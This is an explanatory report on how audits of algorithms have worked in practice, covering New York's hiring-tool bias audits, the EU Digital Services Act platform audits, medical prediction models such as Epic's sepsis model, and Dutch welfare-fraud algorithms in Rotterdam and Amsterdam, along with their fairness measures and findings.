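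The department replied that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it lacked resources. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised better handling of complaints, more help from the technology office and demonstrations of the tools. It refused to research why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to investigate all the potential violations. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which carries out bias audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement, but their account of the findings agrees with those of the two law firms.

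#### Enforcement in 2026

The department became more aggressive in 2026, though apparently more about prices and subscriptions than hiring. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, and Mayor Zohran Mamdani gave the department more money, staff and technical expertise. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November warning from the law firm WilmerHale to its clients, lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools.

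No fine or lawsuit under Local Law 144 appears to have become public in 2026. The department may have investigated or warned employers privately, since it can begin with a request for information or a cease-and-desist notice. There is no good evidence yet that its new approach has changed how employers comply with the law.

### Would better enforcement have been enough?

A more active department could have fixed some of the problems by demanding documents from employers that claimed to be exempt, rejecting audits based on guessed demographic data, and fining companies that hid their reports. The city could also have collected every audit in one place, which would have made missing updates much easier to spot.

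But many of the failures came from the law itself. If the department store gives its software's score no more weight than work experience, the law doesn't apply and no inspector can act. A covered store can still publish a ratio based on the median or on other companies' applicants. The law's definition of a covered tool probably did the most harm, because it determines whether an audit is required, and outsiders can't check how an employer weighs a score. Wright and colleagues would instead cover any system that turns applicants' data into a simple score or ranking, however the employer claims to use it.

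A broader definition would make the legal risk of publishing more important, because more employers would have results they want to withhold. Wright and colleagues discuss a "safe harbor" that would protect employers from some liability for results they disclose. This might lead employers to disclose more bad results, but it could also make it harder for applicants to get compensation when a tool has discriminated against them. A registry would make reports easier to find, but employers would still have a legal reason to withhold them.

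The most serious problem is that the law doesn't require employers to act on a bad result. A covered employer could hire an excellent auditor, publish an alarming impact ratio and keep using the tool. The Ada Lovelace Institute recommends designing audit laws so that results lead to meaningful outcomes and people have a way to challenge them. One option would be to set a minimum impact ratio, although Wright and colleagues acknowledge that any minimum would be arbitrary and blunt. It would also give auditors and employers a stronger incentive to choose favourable data.

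### Did the law achieve anything?

The law did give auditors a common test, which hardly existed for commercial hiring tools before. Some auditors told Groves and colleagues that clients had started documenting their AI systems and discussing them more widely among staff. These auditors also sell advice on responsible AI, so they have an interest in reporting this, but having to count which applicants advance plausibly makes a company more attentive. Dutch civil servants who filled in algorithm registers reported a similar benefit.

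At least one employer told Wright and colleagues that it had chosen not to use automated tools for jobs in New York but still used them elsewhere. Whether that helped applicants depends on what replaced the tools. Human recruiters discriminate too, as the experiments with fictitious résumés showed, and Local Law 144 doesn't require anyone to audit them.

Nobody knows whether hiring in New York became fairer. No comparable figures exist from before the law, employers with bad results can avoid publishing them, and few reports cover the same tool with new data from one year to the next. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 follow-ups to only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, and some of those appeared to use data from the same period as the earlier report.

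Later state laws rely less on audits. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, and has required them to notify employees when they use it. From October 2027, a Connecticut law will require employers to give applicants and employees written notice. Nelson Mullins notes that neither state requires formal bias audits, but that Connecticut's courts may consider an employer's anti-bias testing when they judge a discrimination claim. This gives Connecticut employers a reason to test their tools, though they won't have to publish the results.

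## What have yearly audits of large online platforms shown?

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives companies less room than New York's law to decide they don't need an audit. The European Commission designates the largest online platforms and search engines by name, and Article 37 of the Act requires each to commission an independent audit at least once a year. The companies must publish the reports and respond to the auditors' recommendations. The first two rounds of reports came out in late 2024 and late 2025, and the third is partly published.

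### How the audits work

The duty applies to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. They include Facebook, TikTok, Google Search, Booking.com and Wikipedia. In August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine and Roblox and Reddit as platforms (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). A service's first audit period begins four months after the Commission notifies it of its designation, so ChatGPT's first audit report isn't due until around the end of 2027.

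Auditors check dozens of duties. Some are narrow, such as labelling advertisements or acknowledging reports of illegal content. Articles 34 and 35 are much broader, requiring platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include harm to fundamental rights, elections and public health.

The platform hires and pays the auditor. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), which sets the detailed rules, requires the platform to check that a firm is independent and competent before hiring it. Under the Act's conditions on independence, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, the fee can't depend on the result, and a firm can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row.

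Before the audit starts, the platform gives the auditor the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance, and the auditor bases the audit criteria on them. For example, the Act requires platforms to handle users' complaints in a "timely" manner, which Facebook defined as 72 hours, according to Holznagel's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*. An auditor who considers 72 hours too long, but finds that Facebook keeps to it, would normally conclude "positive with comments". Deloitte, which carries out these audits, notes that the final rules dropped any suggestion that auditors could replace the platform's criteria with their own.

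The auditor's conclusion on each duty can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, so a platform that fails one duty gets the same overall result as one that fails 40. If the auditor can't get enough evidence to reach a conclusion, the report must explain why.

If a conclusion is not fully positive, the auditor recommends improvements. The platform then has a month to write an implementation report that accepts each recommendation or justifies refusing it and describes an alternative. It sends the audit and implementation reports to the regulators and must publish them within three months of receiving the audit, though it can remove confidential information. The platform must therefore respond to a bad result, which New York's law doesn't require, but it doesn't necessarily have to change the product.

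### Methods from financial auditing

In the first round, auditors worked under ISAE 3000, an international standard for checking things other than past financial accounts. Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, describe its five ways of gathering evidence. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a video platform confirms receipt when someone reports an illegal video:

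- **Inspection:** the auditor reads the written procedure or the code that sends the confirmation.
- **Observation:** the auditor watches staff process a report.
- **Inquiry:** the auditor asks the responsible manager how the process works.
- **Confirmation:** the auditor asks an outsider, such as a charity that often reports videos, whether it received confirmations.
- **Re-performance:** the auditor carries out the procedure independently to see whether it works as documented.

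These methods suit systems that rarely change, such as a company's payroll checks. A recommender system is the software that selects the posts or videos each person sees. It keeps learning from its users while engineers experiment with it, so audit findings can quickly go out of date.

The delegated regulation allows more ambitious methods, including collecting data from the live platform and trying to defeat its safeguards. But auditors need to test the algorithm itself only if they have reasonable doubts about compliance or consider a test necessary.

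### The first round, late 2024

Nineteen services published audits in the first round. According to Albert's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, three of the "Big Four" accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of these audits. Among the social media platforms, EY audited Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, Pinterest and Snapchat, KPMG audited TikTok, and Deloitte audited LinkedIn. X hired FTI Consulting.

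*From regulation to reality*, an article in KPMG's magazine *Compact*, reports that 18 of the 19 services received a negative overall opinion. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) puts the figure at 84%, or 16 services. It also found that Wikipedia was the only service without a negative conclusion on any duty, which supports the count of 18 if one negative conclusion is enough to make the overall opinion negative.

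The conclusions on individual duties were much milder, with 72% positive, 17% positive with comments and 11% negative. Many of the problems concerned transparency reports, recommender systems and the handling of reports about illegal content.

The auditors also left important gaps. EY reached no conclusion on 14 provisions for Facebook, and KPMG skipped six for TikTok, because the Commission was already investigating the platforms. The European Contact Group, an industry body that includes all three firms, had advised auditors to withhold conclusions in many such cases, arguing that the Commission might have important evidence the auditor hadn't seen. Holznagel finds no basis for this in the Act and points out that these are the duties where another examination would be most useful.

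For YouTube, EY also declined to give any assurance about how the platform designs, operates and monitors its algorithms. It still checked, for instance, that YouTube's public description of its recommender system matched the code and internal documents. KPMG and Deloitte included similar disclaimers in their reports on TikTok and LinkedIn.

On systemic risks, auditors mostly checked whether platforms had followed a process. Platforms must assess the risks of a new feature before launch if it is likely to have a critical impact. The auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer policies on when to do this. They didn't identify any launch that should have had an assessment.

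### Three duties on four platforms

Solarova and colleagues compared how auditors tested the same duties on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first round of audits. They read about 180 pages of published reports and recorded the methods, evidence and conclusions for each duty.

| Duty | YouTube (EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let users change how the platform recommends content | Compared recommendations before and after changing the options | Checked that the option existed and was easy to find | Could not get enough evidence for the whole period |
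| Show minors no ads based on profiling | Reported that YouTube sorts minors from adults with "reasonable accuracy", but gave no method or figures | Accepted the age that users had stated | Did not examine how TikTok determines age, because of a Commission investigation |
| Do not target ads using sensitive data, such as health or religion | Checked that advertisers can't select sensitive categories | Noted that contracts make others responsible for the data in a campaign | Tested whether the system blocks ads containing banned keywords |

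These checks test different things, since a setting can be easy to find and still have almost no effect on what someone sees. Facebook also had to offer a feed that doesn't use profiling, and campaigners complained that the platform didn't save users' choice of it. Holznagel notes that EY didn't treat this as a problem.

KPMG gave TikTok negative conclusions where it admitted that it lacked evidence, while EY gave YouTube positive conclusions for claims that EY hadn't supported with figures. An auditor who is open about the limits of a test can therefore make its client look worse than a competitor. Under the delegated regulation, a negative conclusion is supposed to mean that the auditor is reasonably sure the platform broke a duty, not that the auditor lacked evidence.

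The study covers only the first round and two audit firms. Solarova and colleagues couldn't see the confidential annexes, so EY may have had figures that it didn't publish, but readers of the public reports can't check this.

#### Testing with simulated users

Solarova and colleagues propose adding tests in which software poses as users and records how the platform responds. To check the ban on profiling minors for ads, they would create two groups of accounts that differ only in age, 14 to 17 and 18 to 25. Each account would have an interest, such as gaming or fitness, and watch videos about it to build a history. The software would then use the platform for up to an hour a day for 20 days and count the ads related to that interest. If minors didn't see significantly fewer of these ads than adults, the researchers would conclude that the platform was profiling minors.

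The test needs some refinement because the Act bans these ads for minors altogether. If 30% of adults' ads and 20% of minors' ads matched their interests, the difference could be statistically significant even though the platform was still profiling minors. An ad can also match the video being watched without any profiling. A better test would compare minors who are watching the same video but have different viewing histories. If their ads consistently vary with those histories, profiling is a likely explanation.

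Simulated users would at least show what a platform does over several weeks, and auditors could run the same test on its competitors. Solarova and colleagues acknowledge that the software is hard to build, that it behaves artificially and that such studies are difficult to replicate. It also can't assess staffing or security, for example, so they see it as an addition to conventional audits.

### Who decides what the law means?

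Auditors argue that the Act often doesn't define what they are supposed to check. It sets no number of hours for "timely", and Compact points out that platforms can decide what "user friendly" means. KPMG says the systemic risk duties drew many comments partly because they are worded broadly and subjectively, and it sees a need for more guidance. EY agreed in its contract with Meta, Facebook's owner, not to give opinions on legal interpretation.

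Holznagel replies that auditors have to interpret the law, because otherwise they only check whether a platform follows its own reading of it. Auditors would sometimes disagree, as lower courts do, but he considers that useful. FTI's audit of X supports his argument. The Act requires terms and conditions to be in clear language, so FTI ran readability tests on X's terms and published the benchmark it used. Other auditors might choose a different test, but readers can see the standard X had to meet.

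The auditors' position is still understandable, because the delegated regulation requires them to base their criteria on the platform's benchmarks. Publishing those benchmarks is useful in itself. For example, the public now knows that Facebook would block a user's content for 24 hours after seven violations in a year. Holznagel considers this surprisingly lenient, and regulators can challenge it.

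### X changes its auditor

FTI, which audited X, was the only first-round auditor to reach negative conclusions on systemic risk duties. The Commission was investigating X over the same duties at the time. FTI found that X hadn't properly assessed how its recommender system, content moderation, advertising and use of data affected systemic risks. X claimed to have assessed the data risks separately but didn't produce that assessment.

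FTI also criticised how X had assessed its policy of "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach", under which the platform leaves more borderline posts online but shows them to fewer people. X had treated the policy only as a way to reduce risk, but FTI expected it to consider the risks of leaving the posts up as well.

X refused to implement these recommendations, citing the Commission's investigation, uncertainty about the law and the possibility that the Commission would disagree with FTI. For the second round, X hired BDO, a member of the European Contact Group. BDO followed the group's guidance and gave no conclusions on the duties under investigation.

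Albert sees X's change of auditor as an attempt to start over with a more deferential one. The order of events fits that explanation but doesn't prove X's motive. The Act allows platforms to change auditors, and AliExpress did so in the same round. The second report on X has no negative conclusions on individual duties and doesn't show whether X fixed the problems that FTI had found.

### The second round, late 2025

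KPMG analysed 23 reports from the second round of audits. Temu and the pornography site XNXX had not published reports by December 2025. Nineteen services received a negative overall opinion, Snapchat received a positive one with comments, and the pornography site Stripchat received a fully positive one. Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion because of the number of Commission investigations. X received a negative opinion for the same reason, which is odd because the rules require at least one negative conclusion for a negative overall opinion.

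Negative conclusions on individual duties fell from 11% to 6%, but the trend varied between duties.

| Duty | Negative in 2024 | Negative in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people who report content what the platform decided and how to challenge it | 15% | 43% |
| Give priority to reports from officially recognised "trusted flaggers" | 0% | 23% |
| Process reports of illegal content promptly, carefully and objectively | 36% | 14% |
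| Avoid manipulative design | 26% | 5% |
| Explain recommender systems and let users change them | 13–25% | 0% |

With so few reports, one service can move a figure by about five percentage points. The second round also included four new services.

The overall figures may make the improvement look larger than it was, because they appear to leave out duties on which auditors reached no conclusion. Suppose an auditor reaches 90 positive and 10 negative conclusions one year. The next year it repeats the 90 positive ones but reaches no conclusion on the other 10 duties because of an investigation. The negative share falls from 10% to zero, even if the platform has changed nothing.

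Wikipedia went from no negative conclusions to the highest share. Its auditor gave one conclusion for each article of the Act, and KPMG applied that conclusion to every duty in the article, so one serious failure could count several times.

KPMG's figures are the most detailed available, but the firm sells these audits and benefits if companies and regulators see them as worthwhile. Anyone can check its counts against the public reports, but its view that outcomes are steadily improving calls for more caution. Liberties, a civil liberties group, compared the platforms' own risk reports from the two rounds and found no meaningful progress in how the platforms described and addressed threats to elections and public debate.

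### The third round, late 2026

Scott and Jahangir (2026) published their early analysis, *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, on 1 December 2026, when some third-round documents were still missing. There is no full tally of the audit opinions yet.

Most companies now compare their protection of children with guidelines that the Commission published in July 2025. These give auditors a common benchmark, so they don't have to rely on each platform's own. Pornhub again refused to introduce age verification across its site, arguing that this would drive people to less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. Its auditor, FTI, rejected the argument and rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row.

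### Have the audits changed anything?

No clear public case exists of an audit finding that led to a fine or a major product change. By January 2026 the Commission had sent platforms 58 requests for information, 15 of which led to investigations, according to KPMG. TikTok withdrew a rewards programme and LinkedIn stopped letting advertisers target people using sensitive data, but KPMG traces both changes to the Commission's requests rather than to audits.

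Scott (2026), in *EU's Six-Week DSA Review Risks Becoming a Box-Ticking Exercise*, reports that fines under the Act had reached €870 million by 9 December 2026. AliExpress was fined €550 million, the largest amount, and X €120 million, which leaves €200 million for Temu. The Commission had opened its case against X in December 2023, almost a year before the first audits came out. EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts X plan to comply with EU's Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to comply with the rules on transparency and researchers' access to data. Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reports that the US government has announced it will support X's challenge to the fine.

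Audits may still have influenced the Commission privately, since it receives the reports and can use them as evidence. They may also have led to smaller improvements. KPMG found that some services added contact points and languages partway through the audit year, and Compact reports that platforms have hired more compliance staff. But the Act requires much of this anyway, so it is hard to separate the effect of the audits from that of the law.

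TikTok shows how much an audit can leave out. In the company's first audit, KPMG gave no conclusion on the general duty to protect minors. In July 2026 the European Commission accused TikTok of failing to meet the required safety standards for minors, according to MediaPost's *TikTok Safety Policies For Minors Violate Digital Services Act* (2026). In November the European Commission (2026) announced another preliminary finding against the company. Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026) reports that the Commission wanted TikTok to change its recommendations.

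A year earlier, no auditor had given any platform a negative conclusion on its recommender system duties. The two results are compatible because those duties only require platforms to explain their recommendations, let users change them and offer a version without profiling. TikTok could do all of that and still have a harmful feed. Harm from the feed falls under the systemic risk duties. On those, auditors have mostly checked procedures or, during investigations, given no conclusion.

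On 4 December 2026 the Commission opened a six-week consultation on how well the Act is working. It could use the review to decide whether auditors may keep skipping duties that are under investigation. Albert noted that the Commission had not formally addressed this question after the second round.

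## What have audits found in health care and public benefits?

Auditors of large platforms have mostly checked whether companies follow procedures. In health care and public benefits, researchers, public auditors and journalists have sometimes obtained the records needed to compare a system's scores with what happened to people. Their findings are more specific and show which kinds of checks might have caught each fault earlier.

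### A care programme that used cost to measure need

Many American health systems use commercial software to choose which patients with complex illnesses receive extra help. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores from one widely used product with the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at an academic hospital.

Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. At the score that automatically qualified patients for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. The algorithm predicted how much a patient's care would cost rather than how ill the patient was. Because Black patients had less access to care, their care cost less than that of equally ill white patients, and the algorithm ranked them lower. The researchers calculated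 that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The researchers could show this because they had scores, health records and costs for the same patients. With the scores alone, they could have counted how many Black patients qualified, but they couldn't have shown that those who missed out were sicker. Testing the product against its own target, cost, would also have missed the problem, because Black and white patients with the same score later had similar costs.

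The vendor repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients nationwide and found the same bias. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* points out that the original finding concerned one algorithm at one medical centre, but the vendor's result makes it unlikely that this hospital was an exception. The vendor and the researchers then tried a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost, which reduced the bias by 84%. This experiment doesn't show how many hospitals later received a corrected product.

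### A sepsis alarm that varied between hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and patients do better if doctors treat it early. Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records to more than half of American hospitals, sells a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis throughout their stay. Wong and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system.

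A common measure of such models is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a random patient with sepsis scores higher than a random patient without it. Random guessing would achieve 0.5 and a perfect model 1. According to McNemar, in *Data Questions Sepsis Prediction Models, Predictive Analytics*, Epic's information sheet gave figures between 0.76 and 0.83. The researchers measured 0.63, which McNemar mistakenly reports as the model identifying 63% of patients at risk. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* reports that the model detected 33% of sepsis cases and that only 12% of its alerts were correct. In every 1,000 hospital stays, the model raised alerts in roughly 180, of which 22 involved sepsis, and missed another 44 sepsis cases.

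The researchers didn't need Epic's code because they worked for a health system that used the model and could link its scores to their own patients' records. Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes part of the shortfall in accuracy to Epic's training data, which counted every case billed as sepsis even though billing codes don't reliably show who had it. The model also used antibiotic orders as a predictor, although a doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection.

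Epic objected that the researchers hadn't calibrated the model for their patients, had defined sepsis differently and had ignored two earlier studies, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*. The first objection has some merit, because retraining the model on Michigan's patients might have changed the AUC, though moving the alert threshold wouldn't have. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests with AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, so neither Michigan's result nor Epic's shows how well the model works at every hospital. Researchers later studied more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals to find out what explained this variation, according to the University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model’s ability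 to predict depends on hospital factors*.

#### The revised model

Epic released a new version in August 2022 that adopted the international consensus definition of sepsis and let hospitals retrain the model on their own past patients. Epic began this work in February 2021, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*. The Michigan results came out four months later, so their publication didn't start the revision, although it may have influenced it.

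Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version of the sepsis model on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. Each system had retrained the model on local data. The new version outperformed the old one at all four, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84. To compare the sites, the researchers found the score at which the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases at each one.

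| Health system | AUC | Score that catches 60% of cases | Patients above that score who developed sepsis | Sepsis cases left out of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

If Michigan copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would miss many more patients than it expected. Following Epic's advice, the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis within the first hour and had no blood count yet, so catching 60% of the remaining cases at Michigan means catching only about 42% of all cases. Most alerts at every site were false alarms.

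In August 2025, Epic reported that 95 health care organisations used the new version and more than 100 still used the original.

### Who checks medical AI now?

Much of the work of checking algorithms falls to hospitals. MedCity News (2021) found that several hospitals used algorithms to predict Covid-19 diagnosis or progression, none of which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared. Hospitals had to check for themselves whether the tools worked on their patients. Nong and colleagues reported in *Health Affairs* in 2025 that 65% of American hospitals used predictive models. Of those hospitals, 61% had checked a model's accuracy on their own data and 44% had checked for bias.

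The Coalition for Health AI, whose members include hospitals and technology companies, wants to share this work through a network of assurance laboratories. A laboratory would test a vendor's tool on data from several hospitals, so a small hospital would have results to start from. The coalition has also created a standard model card for vendors to fill in and a registry to publish the cards. Such laboratories could have exposed the weakness of Epic's first model. But the four sites' different thresholds show that a hospital would still need to test a good model on its own patients.

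In September 2025 the coalition and the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, published voluntary guidance on using AI, including how to monitor tools after launch, assess bias and report safety problems confidentially. The two organisations planned to follow it with voluntary certification for hospitals. Patients would still need to ask whether a certified hospital had tested a particular tool, as they would with a certificate for an AI management system.

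The FDA's public list of AI-enabled medical devices passed 1,200 entries in 2025. Each entry includes the device's name, its maker and the date of the FDA's decision. The list has no data on how the devices perform in hospitals, and it leaves out software that the FDA has never authorised. The algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied would probably not qualify for the list, since it allocates places in a programme rather than diagnosing or treating anyone.

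### Nine Dutch government algorithms

The Netherlands has examined its government's algorithms unusually thoroughly, partly because of a scandal in which the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefits fraud over six years. Most of the parents were migrants or the children of migrants. An algorithm helped select people for investigation. The government resigned over the affair in 2021.

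The Netherlands Court of Audit, which checks central government's spending and performance, had no official standard for algorithms, so it wrote basic requirements in consultation with government organisations. Of the nine algorithms it tested, three met all the requirements (*An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government*, 2022). One matched traffic fines to vehicle registration numbers, one was used to assess whether people were medically fit to drive, and one checked benefit payments.

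The other six had weaknesses. The police didn't check for bias in their system for predicting when and where crimes would happen. The National Office for Identity Data couldn't independently verify whether its software correctly judged the quality of passport photographs, which could lead to discrimination. That office and the migration directorate had outsourced their algorithms without agreeing on responsibilities with the supplier. Six of the nine organisations didn't know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data.

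Most of these findings concern missing safeguards rather than measured harm. The Court found that nobody checked the police system for bias, not that the system was biased. It chose the nine systems partly for their risk and impact on people, so the failure rate can't be applied to the government as a whole.

The minister responsible for digitisation promised to work with the organisations on the problems. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) calls the response of the police and the migration service "particularly worrying". It also warns that switching off an algorithm has drawbacks. When the Social Insurance Bank dropped one that assessed applications for personal care budgets, staff had more manual work and fewer warnings of possible misuse.

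Two years later, the Netherlands Court of Audit surveyed 70 organisations for *Focus on AI in central government* (2024). They reported 433 AI systems, many of them experimental, but had not weighed the risks against the benefits for more than half of the systems. Only 5% of the systems were in the national Algorithm Register. The Court also found that organisations had an incentive to classify systems as low-risk. Canadian departments have a similar incentive, because a lower impact level spares them some duties.

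In June 2026 the Dutch standards body NEN published a guideline that public bodies can use to assess whether profiling algorithms are fair. The research organisation TNO helped to write it and introduces it in *Fair profiling with algorithms?* (2026). Staff may not always follow it, however. Utrecht's audit office, Rekenkamer Utrecht, found that city employees didn't always follow the existing rules on algorithms (*Publiekssamenvatting Rekenkamerrapport ‘Verantwoord omgaan met algoritmes’*, 2025).

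### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a machine learning model, which the consultancy Accenture had helped to build, to choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. The model calculated a risk score from 315 pieces of information, including age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. The city selected about 1,000 people a year this way on average. Some only had to send in documents, but investigators searched the homes of others.

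The city's audit office, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, was the first to warn publicly about the model. Its 2021 report, *Gekleurde technologie* ("coloured technology"), concluded that the model could produce biased results, for instance because low literacy could stand in for ethnic origin. The office also found that the city didn't evaluate whether its algorithms worked better than older methods. The city accepted all six of the office's recommendations.

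Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, later measured how the model treated different people. After almost two years of requests, the city gave them the code and the model. It refused to release the training data but accidentally included the data in charts it sent. The journalists could then change one characteristic at a time. For example, they ran the model on one copy of the data in which everyone was a woman and another in which everyone was a man.

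Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to be flagged, and people with poor Dutch were about 2.2 times as likely as people with good Dutch. When the journalists combined several characteristics, a migrant mother was more than five times as likely to be flagged as a single Dutch man. The model's accuracy did little to justify this treatment. According to the city's internal documents, it was 50% more accurate than random selection. Random checks found violations in about 21% of cases, so the model might have found them in about 32%.

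The journalists never learned which people in the data had broken the rules, so they could show that the model gave women higher scores, but not that it was wrong about women more often. The training data also underrepresented young people, with only 52 people under 27 when a representative set of that size would have had about 880. Age affected the score more than any other factor.

Rotterdam's code included a bias test, but the city confirmed that staff had not used it. The city said it suspended the model in 2021 because similar internal assessments had found bias it couldn't remove. The journalists explained the problem in detail in 2023, after the city had already suspended the model.

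#### Which characteristics are acceptable?

Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit organisation, asked an independent committee to judge the characteristics Rotterdam had used to profile benefit recipients. El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues (2023), in *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering*, report that the committee would allow this kind of profiling under strict conditions. It accepted the use of age, missed appointments and living arrangements, but rejected gender, postcode, low literacy, number of children and visits to a psychologist. It considered Rotterdam's type of model too complex to explain. It also recommended continuing random checks, because a model trained only on the people it selects gets no data about the others.

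The committee's advice isn't binding, and others have reached different conclusions. In Amsterdam, a council representing welfare recipients called the use of age discriminatory. An auditor can measure how much age affects a score, but someone still has to decide whether that effect is acceptable.

Rotterdam has since created a system for overseeing its algorithms, with mixed results. Gemeente.nu's *Gemeenten worstelen met ethische risico's AI deel 2* reports that the audit office identified more than 60 possibly risky algorithms in a second investigation. The city's register listed only 20, eight of them high-risk. The office called internal supervision weak and argued that elected politicians, not civil servants, should decide which ethical risks are acceptable.

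### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to avoid these mistakes. In 2019, its welfare department began designing Smart Check, an algorithm to help decide which benefit applications to investigate. Caseworkers made that decision at the time, and more than half of the resulting investigations found no wrongdoing. Investigators can demand bank records and visit people's homes, and applicants may get their payments late. The city hoped the algorithm would reduce the number of investigations and increase the share that found errors.

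The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by Lighthouse, *MIT Technology Review* and the newspaper *Trouw*, describes the experiment in detail.

#### Safeguards and outside reviews

The city chose an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model that lets people see how much each piece of information adds to a score. The model used 15 characteristics, such as assets, previous benefits and the number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid indirect clues to ethnicity such as postcodes. The city also assessed the effects on privacy and human rights and trained staff not to trust the model too readily. An employee decided whether each flagged application needed investigation.

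Amsterdam's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and Deloitte reviewed and approved the project, but the Participation Council, an advisory body of benefit recipients and their representatives, opposed it. The city presented the plan in late 2021 and removed some characteristics, including age, in response to the council's criticism. In March 2022 the council still called for the project to stop, because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent and it considered it disproportionate to use so much personal data to find them.

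Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, also objected. He warned that equal treatment of migrants and non-migrants overall would not guarantee equal treatment of subgroups such as migrant women. He thought the city had used every recommended tool on "something that is fundamentally a bad idea".

#### What should be equal?

The city had to choose a definition of fairness before it could test for bias. Lighthouse Reports calculated several fairness measures for the first version of the model.

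| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants | Who fares worse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% | Non-Dutch |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% | Non-Dutch |
| Share flagged among those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% | Non-Dutch |
| Share wrongly flagged among those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% | Dutch |

Amsterdam chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. The fourth can point the other way because the share of a group that is wrongly flagged equals the share flagged multiplied by the error rate among those flagged. For Dutch applicants, that is 34.6% × 39.6% = 13.7%. If the model still flagged 53% of non-Dutch applicants but wrongly flagged only 13.7% of the group, its error rate among those flagged would be about 26%, further from the 39.6% for Dutch applicants.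 As long as the model flags the groups at different rates, it can't make both measures equal across the groups unless it makes no mistakes.

#### Bias before the pilot

In 2022 the city ran the model on applications from the previous year. Experts checked the applications it flagged, without any consequences for the applicants. Non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely than Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as people with a Western one. Men were 14% more likely than women to be wrongly flagged.

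The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which organisations rarely do before introducing an algorithm. The caseworkers were biased in the opposite direction and more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the data scientists changed how much weight it gave to past cases. Among applications that had deserved investigation, they gave Western applicants more weight and non-Western applicants less. Among the others, they did the reverse. This weakened the link the model had learned between nationality and suspicion. On the same test applications, the model now wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants. Internal tests also suggested it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

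The correction addressed only nationality. Among applicants with nothing to investigate, full-time parents were already more likely than others to be flagged, and this gap grew after the correction.

#### The pilot

In the spring and summer of 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the model, and this time the results affected real people. The model was again biased, but in the opposite direction. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. The model also increased the number of investigations and was barely better than caseworkers at finding applications that warranted investigation.

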